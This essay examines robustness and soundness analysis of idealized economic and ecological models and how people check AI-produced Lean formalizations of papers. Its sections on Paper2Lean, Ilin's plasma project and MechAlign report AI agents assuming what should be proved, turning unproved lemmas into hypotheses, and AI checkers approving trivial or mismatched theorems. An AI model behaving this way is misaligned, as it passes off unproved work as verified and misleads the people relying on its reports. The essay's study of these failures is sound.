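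In their probabilistic version, given that *R* is true, the probability of deriving it with one tractability assumption should not depend on whether it can be derived with another. Margherita Harris argued in *The epistemic value of independent lies* (2021) that this kind of independence is unfeasible. The problem is that if *C* really produces *R*, a successful derivation with one simplification makes success with the next more likely. A later defence of the method, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, concedes that robust models violate the condition and that agreement among models is not enough to conclude that their shared result is true, but maintains that robustness analysis is still worthwhile. Others defend a stronger role for it. Casini and Landes, for example, do so with Bayesian methods in *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis* (2022).

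The modest version of the claim still holds. A proof of *R* from *C* and *V*₂ shows that *R* doesn't need *V*₁, so a critic can no longer dismiss *R* merely because *V*₁ is false. But the critic can still point out that *V*₂ is false too.

### Idealizations that nobody varied

Researchers never vary every false assumption. In *Buyer beware*, Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011) conclude that robustness analysis is a method of discovery, not confirmation. One of their examples is Henry Horn's model of how the mix of tree species in a forest changes over time. Horn checked whether his result depended on the false assumption that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one, but he did not vary other false assumptions. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova argue that robustness analysis confirms a result only if it is *absolute*, meaning that for every doubtful assumption, researchers have found a true one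 that gives the same result.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, answer that no model could pass this test, because only reality contains no idealizations. By the same standard, a model with a slightly wrong value for the gravitational constant would not represent gravity at all. They agree that one check, like Horn's, isn't enough to make a result credible, and that robustness analysis is no substitute for data. They think confidence should grow gradually as different researchers vary different assumptions, especially since rivals have an incentive to show that a result is fragile.

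The comparison with gravity helps them less than it seems to. Their value for the constant is about 0.3% too low, which makes the calculated force too low by the same proportion, so a physicist can tell that the error is harmless for most purposes. But they acknowledged in 2010 that economists have no fundamental theory for working out how much each idealization distorts a result. Demanding perfection is unreasonable, but without a way to measure the remaining errors, nobody can say how much confidence a given number of successful checks justifies.

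### Assumptions that come as a package

The argument for robustness analysis is clearest when researchers replace one assumption and keep the rest. Panjwani and Lehtinen cite Chiara Lisciandra's objection that this is seldom possible. Modellers choose tractability assumptions because they fit together mathematically, so replacing one often changes the whole model's structure. Ottaviano and his co-authors, for example, changed both transport costs and consumer preferences. In a climate model, changing how clouds form also affects the simulated oceans and ice.

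Suppose *A*₁ and *B*₁ are the old simplifications and *A*₂ and *B*₂ the new ones. Researchers then have two proofs:

$$C,A_1,B_1\vdash R\qquad\text{and}\qquad C,A_2,B_2\vdash R$$

These proofs don't cover *A*₁ with *B*₂, and they don't show that *R* is insensitive to either assumption by itself. If the second proof had failed, researchers wouldn't know which change was responsible.

Kuorikoski and colleagues see an advantage in replacing the whole model. They cite Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman, who first derived the Volterra principle from equations with various rates of hunting and limits on appetite, and then found it again in computer simulations in which each animal follows its own rules. The simulations simplify how individual animals behave and move, and these simplifications have little in common with those made about whole populations. The same error is therefore less likely to affect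 both kinds of model in the same way. This is a good way to test whether the principle depends on the original equations as a whole, but it doesn't show whether one particular assumption is harmless. Kuorikoski and colleagues also admit that a new type of model brings different idealizations, not necessarily fewer.

### Keeping only what is true

Panjwani and Lehtinen propose removing the false assumptions instead of varying them. In their method, *soundness analysis*, *M* is the original model, *c* is a conclusion that someone has derived from it, and *T* is a set of statements that are true of the real system. The task is to find a set of premises *P* such that

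$$P\subset T,\qquad M\models P,\qquad P\vdash c,\qquad c\notin P$$

So the premises must be true of the real system and true in the model, and they must entail the conclusion *c* without including it. Since they are true in the model, the original model already contained the sound argument, mixed in with falsehoods. The premises could still beg the question, because excluding *c* doesn't exclude a reworded version of it.

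A result that passes this test no longer depends on any "independent lies". Varying the other assumptions makes no difference because the proof doesn't use them.

### Post-Soviet Russia without the calculus

Panjwani and Lehtinen's example is Hoff and Stiglitz's model of Russia after privatization. Each owner of a firm either strips its assets or invests in it. With *f* as the firm's current output and *θ* as the owner's asset-stripping ability, stripping pays *f* + *θ*. Investing pays *f* + *g* minus a cost, where *g* is the firm's growth. The cost is *I_L* if the rule of law arrives and a larger amount, *I_N*, if it doesn't. If the rule of law has probability *π*, stripping pays better on average for owners whose ability is above

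$$\theta^*=g-\pi I_L-(1-\pi)I_N$$

These owners, a share *x* of all owners, favour the status quo. The probability *π* in turn depends on *x*, and in equilibrium that probability leads to the same share *x*.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Let *g* = 0.9, *I_L* = 0.2 and *I_N* = 0.7, so that *θ*\* = 0.2 + 0.5*π*. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then *x* = 0.8 − 0.5*π*. If also *π* = 1 − *x*, the equilibrium is *x* = 0.6 and *π* = 0.4. Now suppose foreign pressure adds 0.1 to the probability for any given *x* in this region. The share of owners who favour the status quo falls by 5 percentage points. This raises the probability by another 0.05, which lowers the share by another 2.5 points, and so on. The total fall is

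$$5+2.5+1.25+\dots=10\text{ points}$$

which is twice the direct effect. Hoff and Stiglitz derived this multiplier from the implicit function theorem, which requires smooth functions.

The table shows which parts of the model Panjwani and Lehtinen turned into their three premises about direction, and which they dropped:

| In Hoff and Stiglitz's model | What remains |
|---|---|
| Shares, probabilities and abilities are real numbers from 0 to 1 | Each can be ranked from lower to higher |
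| *π* is a differentiable function of *x* with a negative slope | The larger the status quo group, the less likely the rule of law |
| The formula for *θ*\* | The likelier the rule of law, the higher the ability above which owners favour the status quo |
| A distribution of abilities over a continuum of owners | The higher that cutoff, the smaller the status quo group |
| Two periods, one firm per owner, the payoffs, strategic rationality, and a majority who would gain from investing under the rule of law | Nothing |

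Call the three remaining relationships *π*, *Θ* and *F*, so that *π*(*x*) is the probability for a group of size *x*, *Θ*(*p*) is the cutoff for a probability *p*, and *F*(*s*) is the size of the group for a cutoff *s*. Suppose the group has size *x* = *F*(*Θ*(*p*)), and an outside event raises the probability at that size from *p* to *p*\*. The proof takes three steps:

1. The cutoff rises: *Θ*(*p*\*) > *Θ*(*p*).
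2. The group shrinks to *x*\* = *F*(*Θ*(*p*\*)), which is less than *x*. This is the direct effect.
3. The smaller group makes the rule of law likelier still: *π*(*x*\*) > *π*(*x*) = *p*\*.

The higher probability leads back to step 1, and the group shrinks again, which is the indirect effect. No step uses calculus or refers to an individual owner.

### One idealization left over

The argument still contains a false premise, that a higher cutoff always means a smaller group. Russia had a finite number of owners, so if nobody's ability lies between the old cutoff and the new one, raising the cutoff changes nobody's mind and the group stays the same size. The premise is true for a continuum of owners, which is the idealization that Panjwani and Lehtinen meant to remove.

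They say that the scale of probabilities could be as coarse as low, medium and high, but their premises rule this out. Different probabilities must produce groups of different sizes, and vice versa, so there must be exactly three sizes. The smallest group must then go with "high", the middle one with "medium" and the largest with "low". No outside event can raise the probability for a group of a given size without breaking this pattern. Any finite scale has the same problem. Panjwani and Lehtinen themselves count a premise as false if only an infinite structure could satisfy it.

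Weakening the premises once more fixes this. The new premises are that a larger status quo group never makes the rule of law more likely, a more likely rule of law never lowers the cutoff, and a higher cutoff never enlarges the group. These could all be true of a finite country. The same three steps then prove that the indirect effect never works against the direct one. Whether the indirect effect adds anything is an empirical question about Russia. It depends on whether the first owners to change their minds raise the probability of the rule of law enough to persuade others.

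### How much this establishes

The example shows that Hoff and Stiglitz didn't need calculus for a conclusion about direction. The directions alone don't determine the size of the total effect, though. If *I_N* exceeded *I_L* by only 0.1 in the numerical example, the directions would be the same, but the total effect would be 1.11 times the direct effect instead of twice as large.

The conclusion also holds only if other things are equal. Panjwani and Lehtinen attach this clause to every result of soundness analysis, because leaving a factor out of a model is an abstraction, and the method can't show whether the missing factor matters. If oligarchs responded to growing support for the rule of law by bribing more judges, the rule of law might not become more likely. The clause lets them apply the method even to theorems that omit factors known to be important. But it also means that anyone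 explaining what happened in the 1990s, when much was changing at once, has to argue separately that nothing else cancelled the effect.

It is an open question how many other models allow such a derivation. The philosopher Collin Rice argues that idealizations often run through a whole model, including its description of the causes that matter, so that nobody can separate the true parts from the false ones. Panjwani and Lehtinen answer that a precise formula usually implies vaguer statements, which may be true even if the formula isn't. Their example proves that separation is sometimes possible, and they think the Hoff-Stiglitz model is typical of many others. They also expect many results to fail the test because those results depend on false assumptions. Kuorikoski and colleagues are less hopeful. They mention that the Volterra principle was eventually proved without its doubtful assumptions,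 but regard such cases as exceptions.

Even for Hoff and Stiglitz's model, Panjwani and Lehtinen re-derived only one of the two main results, the multiplier. The three directions they kept are not enough to derive the other, which is that, under certain conditions, the same country could settle into either the rule of law or the status quo. The numerical example satisfies all three and has just one equilibrium. Deriving the second result would require adding a premise about how strongly owners respond to the probability of the rule of law, or how strongly that probability responds to them.

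## What people still have to check

Panjwani and Lehtinen reduced part of a model of post-Soviet Russia to a few claims about direction, but a historian still has to find out whether those claims were true. Every technique for weakening premises leaves work like this for people to do. In the speed-limit argument, the council would still face these questions:

| Question | Example | Who could check | Evidence |
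|---|---|---|---|
| Are the remaining premises true? | Average speed falls by at least 3.5 km/h | Traffic engineers | Speeds before and after similar changes in other towns |
| Do people accept the value judgments? | Preventing ten injuries a year makes the limit worthwhile | The council and its voters | Public debate |
| Does the formal statement mean what people think? | *b* counts injuries that hospitals treat | Someone who knows both Lean and road-safety data | The statement and its definitions, set against the council's own wording |
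| Is the range or model family wide enough? | A fall of 3.5 to 5 km/h | Statisticians and critics of the plan | How often the results of earlier forecasts fell outside their stated ranges |
| Does the proof checker work? | Lean accepted the proof | Anyone with a computer | The verdict of an independently written checker |

Checking the proof checker takes the least effort, and people who disagree about speed limits will get the same answer. Choosing a range is harder, because one wide enough to satisfy critics may no longer support the conclusion. Matching the formal statement to the claim requires someone who can read Lean and knows what the council meant. Few people meet both requirements, but several tools released in 2026 reduce how much they have to read.

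### Reading statements instead of proofs

Garg's EconCSLib shows how much reading a proof assistant can save. In July 2026 it contained 986,391 lines of Lean, covering 20 complete papers and parts of four others. Reviewers can skip almost all of this because Lean has checked the proofs. Each paper has a short file of its definitions and theorems without the proofs. For a paper on surge pricing for drivers, the AI wrote 142,948 lines, but a reviewer needs to compare only 36 statements with the original paper.

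A dashboard shows each Lean statement next to the corresponding statement in the paper. It also shows a translation into ordinary mathematical notation, which a language model wrote from the Lean code without seeing the paper. Someone who knows little Lean can compare this translation with the paper's statement, though a mistake in the translation could hide a mistake in the code. The project, now called AppliedModelingLib, advises reviewers to begin with a report that lists the remaining assumptions and any departures from the paper's proofs.

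So far, people have reviewed only 10 of the 865 statements in Garg's progress table, all 10 from one paper. He expects that most users won't know enough Lean to check the translations and won't want to make the effort. He says he also finds it hard to tell whether the Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among uncertain options, is right. For now he relies on language models to compare the statements, and he warns that these models may repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote the code.

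*PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a tool for formalizing a paper with help from its author, who knows what each statement should mean. The tool displays every hypothesis of a Lean theorem beside the assumption it represents in the paper, and marks any hypothesis that the text doesn't mention. If the paper relies on a published result that would take too much work to formalize, the tool makes that result an explicit hypothesis and includes it in the final report. If a sentence's meaning is unclear from context, the tool asks the author.

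The tool's developers tried it on one of their own papers, which estimates the effect of a treatment under extreme conditions. Five of the paper's seven results were false as printed. One formula assumed that people who got the treatment and people who didn't would respond to it equally well overall. The AI reviewer found a counterexample. Suppose half the people get the treatment, and they benefit greatly from it in extreme conditions but little in ordinary ones. The other half would benefit greatly in ordinary conditions but little in extreme ones. Overall, the two halves respond equally well, so the paper's assumptions hold. But in extreme conditions only the treated half would benefit much, and the formula uses only that half's outcomes, so it gives twice the true effect.

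In correcting the printed result, the developers added several premises, including one that the two groups would respond alike on average under any given conditions. Readers can therefore see what they need to judge. The tool also listed 94 places where it had chosen one reading of the text.

*Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* separates its one assumption about the outside world from the mathematics. The paper is about the stag hunt, a game in which players do best if they all cooperate but a player who cooperates alone does badly. It proves that if players commit through a certain mechanism, declaring that they will cooperate is never worse than the alternative, whatever the others do. The assumption is that the mechanism's declarations faithfully reflect what the players intend.

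The Lean code states this assumption as a separate condition. It proves that the assumption can be true by giving a mechanism that meets it, and that the assumption rules something out by giving one that doesn't. An automatic test also fails if any of the project's 56 declarations starts to depend on a new axiom. People still need a security audit to check whether a real mechanism is truthful.

### How a short list can mislead

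**Assuming what should be proved.** In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents formalize 20 papers on mathematical optimization. Every project compiled without gaps in its proofs. Four experts then compared the formal statements with the papers, two experts per paper. According to the text of *Paper2Lean*, they judged 21 of 494 items unfaithful, but the entries in its table add up to 24 of 497.

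One of the theorems describes motion with dry friction. It states that the speed never increases, and that the speed multiplied by the elapsed time shrinks to zero. This implies that the speed itself shrinks to zero, which the Lean version simply assumed. The system allowed its agents to add a hypothesis after repeated failures to find a proof, if they decided that an assumption was missing. In another case, the hypothesis and the conclusion were the same statement. Stripped of its details, the theorem was:

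```lean
theorem remark (P : Prop) : P → P := id
```

The function `id` returns its input unchanged. An AI checker had approved the statement. Software can catch such cases by testing whether a single hypothesis entails the conclusion with almost no further work. For subtler cases, reviewers have to match each hypothesis to an assumption in the paper and ask for a proof of any hypothesis without a match.

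A hypothesis in the Lean version can be correct even if the paper's theorem doesn't state it. In one of the 20 papers, the proof of a theorem about an algorithm says that "by hypothesis" the algorithm's steps shrink to zero, but the theorem never mentions this. The experts accepted the Lean version that added this hypothesis. Reviewers may therefore need to read the paper's proof as well as its theorem.

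**Unproved steps left as hypotheses.** In Ilin's plasma project, the AI added lemmas to the theorem's hypotheses when it couldn't prove them. *An Equidistribution Conjecture for Quotient-Closed and Submodule-Closed Subcategories* (Enomoto, 2026) describes a similar case in algebra. GPT-5.6-Sol worked for eight days on formalizing almost the whole paper, which exposed gaps in the original arguments that several AI reviews had missed. Two days later, a check of the code against the manuscript showed that parts of the main theorem relied on extra hypotheses that nobody had derived from the paper's assumptions. Lean's `#print axioms` command would not have listed these hypotheses, which further work removed by the next day.

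**Premises that contradict each other.** Gödel's original axioms were inconsistent, and a short list of premises can be too. If the council assumes both the forecast of 4 km/h and a survey that puts the fall at 3 km/h or less, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion `C`:

```lean
theorem anything (s : ℝ) (forecast : s = 4) (survey : s ≤ 3)
    (C : Prop) : C := by
  exfalso; linarith
```

The remedy is to prove that some values satisfy all the premises at once. For the original forecast and the rule *b* = 3*s*, this takes one line:

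```lean
example : ∃ s b : ℝ, s = 4 ∧ b = 3 * s := ⟨4, 12, by norm_num⟩
```

Consistent premises can still be so restrictive that the theorem is useless. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, describe a case from FormalSLT, a Lean library for the theory of statistical learning. The theorem is about random quantities that arrive one at a time. Think of *Xₖ* as a gambler's gain in round *k*, and let *Fₖ* stand for everything known before that round. The theorem assumes that the game is fair, which means that the expected gain, given what is known, is zero:

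$$E[X_k \mid F_k]=0$$

An early version of the code also required *Xₖ* to be determined by *Fₖ*, so the gambler would know the gain before the round began. But the expected value of something already known is just its value, so

$$X_k = E[X_k \mid F_k] = 0$$

As first stated, the theorem covered only gamblers who never win or lose anything. The premises would have passed a consistency test, because a game with no stakes satisfies them. To catch the error, a reviewer has to ask for an example with money at stake, such as a one-dollar bet on a coin toss. The corrected version requires only that the gain is known after the round.

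**Definitions that hide assumptions.** If the council defined a "road" as a road where drivers obey the limit, a theorem about all roads would assume obedience without listing it as a premise. Definitions can also leave out part of the conclusion. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MechAlign*, examined an OpenAI manuscript which claims that there is a two-dimensional geometric object with certain properties. The corresponding Lean theorem reads:

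```lean
theorem main : MainStatement
```

To learn what the theorem means, a reader has to look up the definition of `MainStatement`, then the definitions of the terms in it, and so on. None of these definitions requires the object to be two-dimensional. The *n* in the object's definition is its number of vertices, not its dimension. OpenAI discloses the omission in its notes on the project. An AI reviewer with access to the whole project missed it and reported that the theorem matched the claim.

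Shen and colleagues' tool starts from the theorem and collects only the definitions that affect its meaning, leaving out the proofs. For this theorem it kept 24 of 4,550 declarations. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes a similar tool that also lets a team record how confident it is in each definition. According to Qiu and colleagues, it reduced 227 items to 14 for the main theorem of a project on Brownian motion.

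Someone still has to read those definitions. One theorem in EconCSLib states that a function is convex, which means roughly that its graph curves upward. Whoever checks the theorem has to trust the library's definition of "convex", which may be unchecked. One can test the definition by proving in Lean that it includes *x*² and excludes −*x*². This catches gross errors, but a definition could pass both tests and still be wrong in unusual cases.

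### How accurate are the reviewers?

Qiu and colleagues tested how well language models compare Lean statements with their sources. They collected 197 cases from 18 projects, and 110 of the cases had a discrepancy. The most common discrepancy was a mismatch in the premises or in the range of objects covered, which occurred in 48 cases. An AI model proposed the reference answers and referred uncertain cases to a person, so some of the answers may be wrong.

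The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right in 82.7% of cases. With simple instructions, it flagged 81% of the faulty statements and about 14% of the sound ones. More detailed instructions raised these figures to 93% and about 46%. Suppose a project has 500 statements and 25 of them are faulty, which is close to the rate in Bai and colleagues' study. If the model performed equally well there, a person who read only the flagged statements would face the following choice:

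| Instructions | Statements to read | Faults among them | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 86 | 20 | 5 |
| Detailed | 241 | 23 | 2 |
| No model; read everything | 500 | 25 | 0, if the reader never errs |

The model's performance might differ in practice, because Qiu and colleagues found many of their cases by looking for errors that people had already noticed and repaired. The model also sometimes gave the right verdict for the wrong reason. With the detailed instructions, it correctly rejected 101 statements, but a second model judged that only 92 of its explanations agreed with the reference answers.

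The table's last row overstates how well people can check. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether formal rules would keep a player safe and let it finish its task in a simple game of capture the flag. Some participants already knew formal methods. On average, participants were right 45% of the time. They also tended to approve the rules, which made them less accurate when the rules were faulty.

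No study appears to have measured how long people take to check Lean statements or how many errors they miss, so the claim that people can check a list of premises is partly a guess. Medvedev and colleagues counted the lines a scientist had to read but did not time the reading. Bai and colleagues used two experts per paper, which is better than one, but their total would leave out any error that both experts overlooked. Researchers could measure accuracy by planting errors in correct statements and counting how many of them reviewers find.

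### Where verified software has failed

Software offers some evidence about what goes wrong after the proofs are finished. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and his colleagues looked for bugs in three formally verified systems that each run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, but none in the verified protocols that coordinate the computers. Eleven were in the code that connected the verified parts to the network, files and other programs, three were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that checked the proofs.

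One specification failed to require that the system carry out each request only once, so a program that carried out a request twice could still have been verified. One of the tools could report success after the prover had crashed. Fonseca and his colleagues built tests for the boundary between verified and unverified code that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Xuejun Yang and his colleagues reached a similar result in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They tested compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a processor, by generating random programs and comparing what different compilers did with them. They reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had verified most of the translation in Rocq. CompCert sometimes produced wrong code, but the team traced those errors to parts that nobody had verified. After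 the developers fixed the errors, the team found no more wrong code in about six years of processor time.

They also found that CompCert's formal description of one processor left out a limit on the size of certain numbers, so the compiler could produce instructions that the processor didn't have. The assembler, a separate program, rejected these instructions before they could do any harm. CompCert's proof was correct only for the processor as the developers had described it.

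Neither study rules out errors in the verified parts, since testing covers only some of the possible cases. But both support the advice of seL4's developers to worry about the assumptions first. Their list includes a warning about leaks through timing, and in 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let programs on many Intel processors use timing to read memory reserved for the operating system. Users can learn from a published list which kinds of attack the proof doesn't rule out, although the list can't prevent those attacks.

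A council's premises about a speed limit may stay uncertain even when everyone knows exactly what they are, because the council can't keep changing the limit to see what happens, whereas engineers can test a compiler or a network connection millions of times.

### A few hard claims or many easy ones

A shorter list of premises isn't necessarily easier to check. The stag-hunt paper has a single outside assumption, that a mechanism reports people's intentions truthfully, but checking this for a real mechanism could take months. EconCSLib lists 36 statements for the surge-pricing paper, but a reader who knew both Lean and the subject might confirm many of them quickly.

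People still have to check what evidence would settle each premise, and whether those who disagree about the conclusion would accept that evidence. Both sides in the speed-limit debate can look at the same speed measurements. But they may never agree that preventing ten injuries is worth the delay to drivers, even though that premise is quick to read.

Brian Albrecht, the chief economist of the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), makes a related objection about antitrust law, which limits how firms may merge or use their market power. He often uses Lean and thinks a library of formalized economics would help his work. But in an interview with *Fortune*, excerpted in ICLE's *Brian Albrecht on AI, EconLib, and the Future of Economic Theory*, he said that the big antitrust disputes are about questions such as which firms compete with each other and how to define the market, rather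 than about proving results in a model. He did not think AI could formalize these questions yet.

Suppose two supermarket chains with combined sales of $50 million want to merge, and a regulator blocks mergers that create a firm with more than 30% of the market (the numbers and the rule are invented). If the market is the city's supermarkets, with total sales of $100 million, the new firm would have 50%. If the market also includes discount stores and online delivery, with total sales of $250 million, it would have 20%. Lean can check both divisions, but the two sides' lawyers would argue about whether a customer who orders groceries online is shopping in the same market.

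Weakening the premise helps to some extent. The merged firm has more than 30% whenever total sales are below

$$\frac{50}{0.3}\approx 167\ \text{million dollars}$$

so nobody has to settle the exact boundary. If discount stores have sales of $40 million and online delivery $110 million, the regulator's case survives including the discount stores but not online delivery. The dispute is now about online delivery alone. Economists can study whether shoppers would switch to it if supermarkets raised their prices, and they can report the answer as a range.

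But part of the dispute may be about the law itself. Albrecht's example was the appeal in the Google search case, where lawyers were arguing over exactly what the words in an earlier decision about Microsoft meant. A formal argument can state each reading as a premise and show which conclusions depend on it. If the conclusion is the same under every plausible reading, the court doesn't need to choose between them. Otherwise, judges have to choose, using precedent and legal argument. In a big case, the parties are often arguing over the wording because the outcome depends on it.
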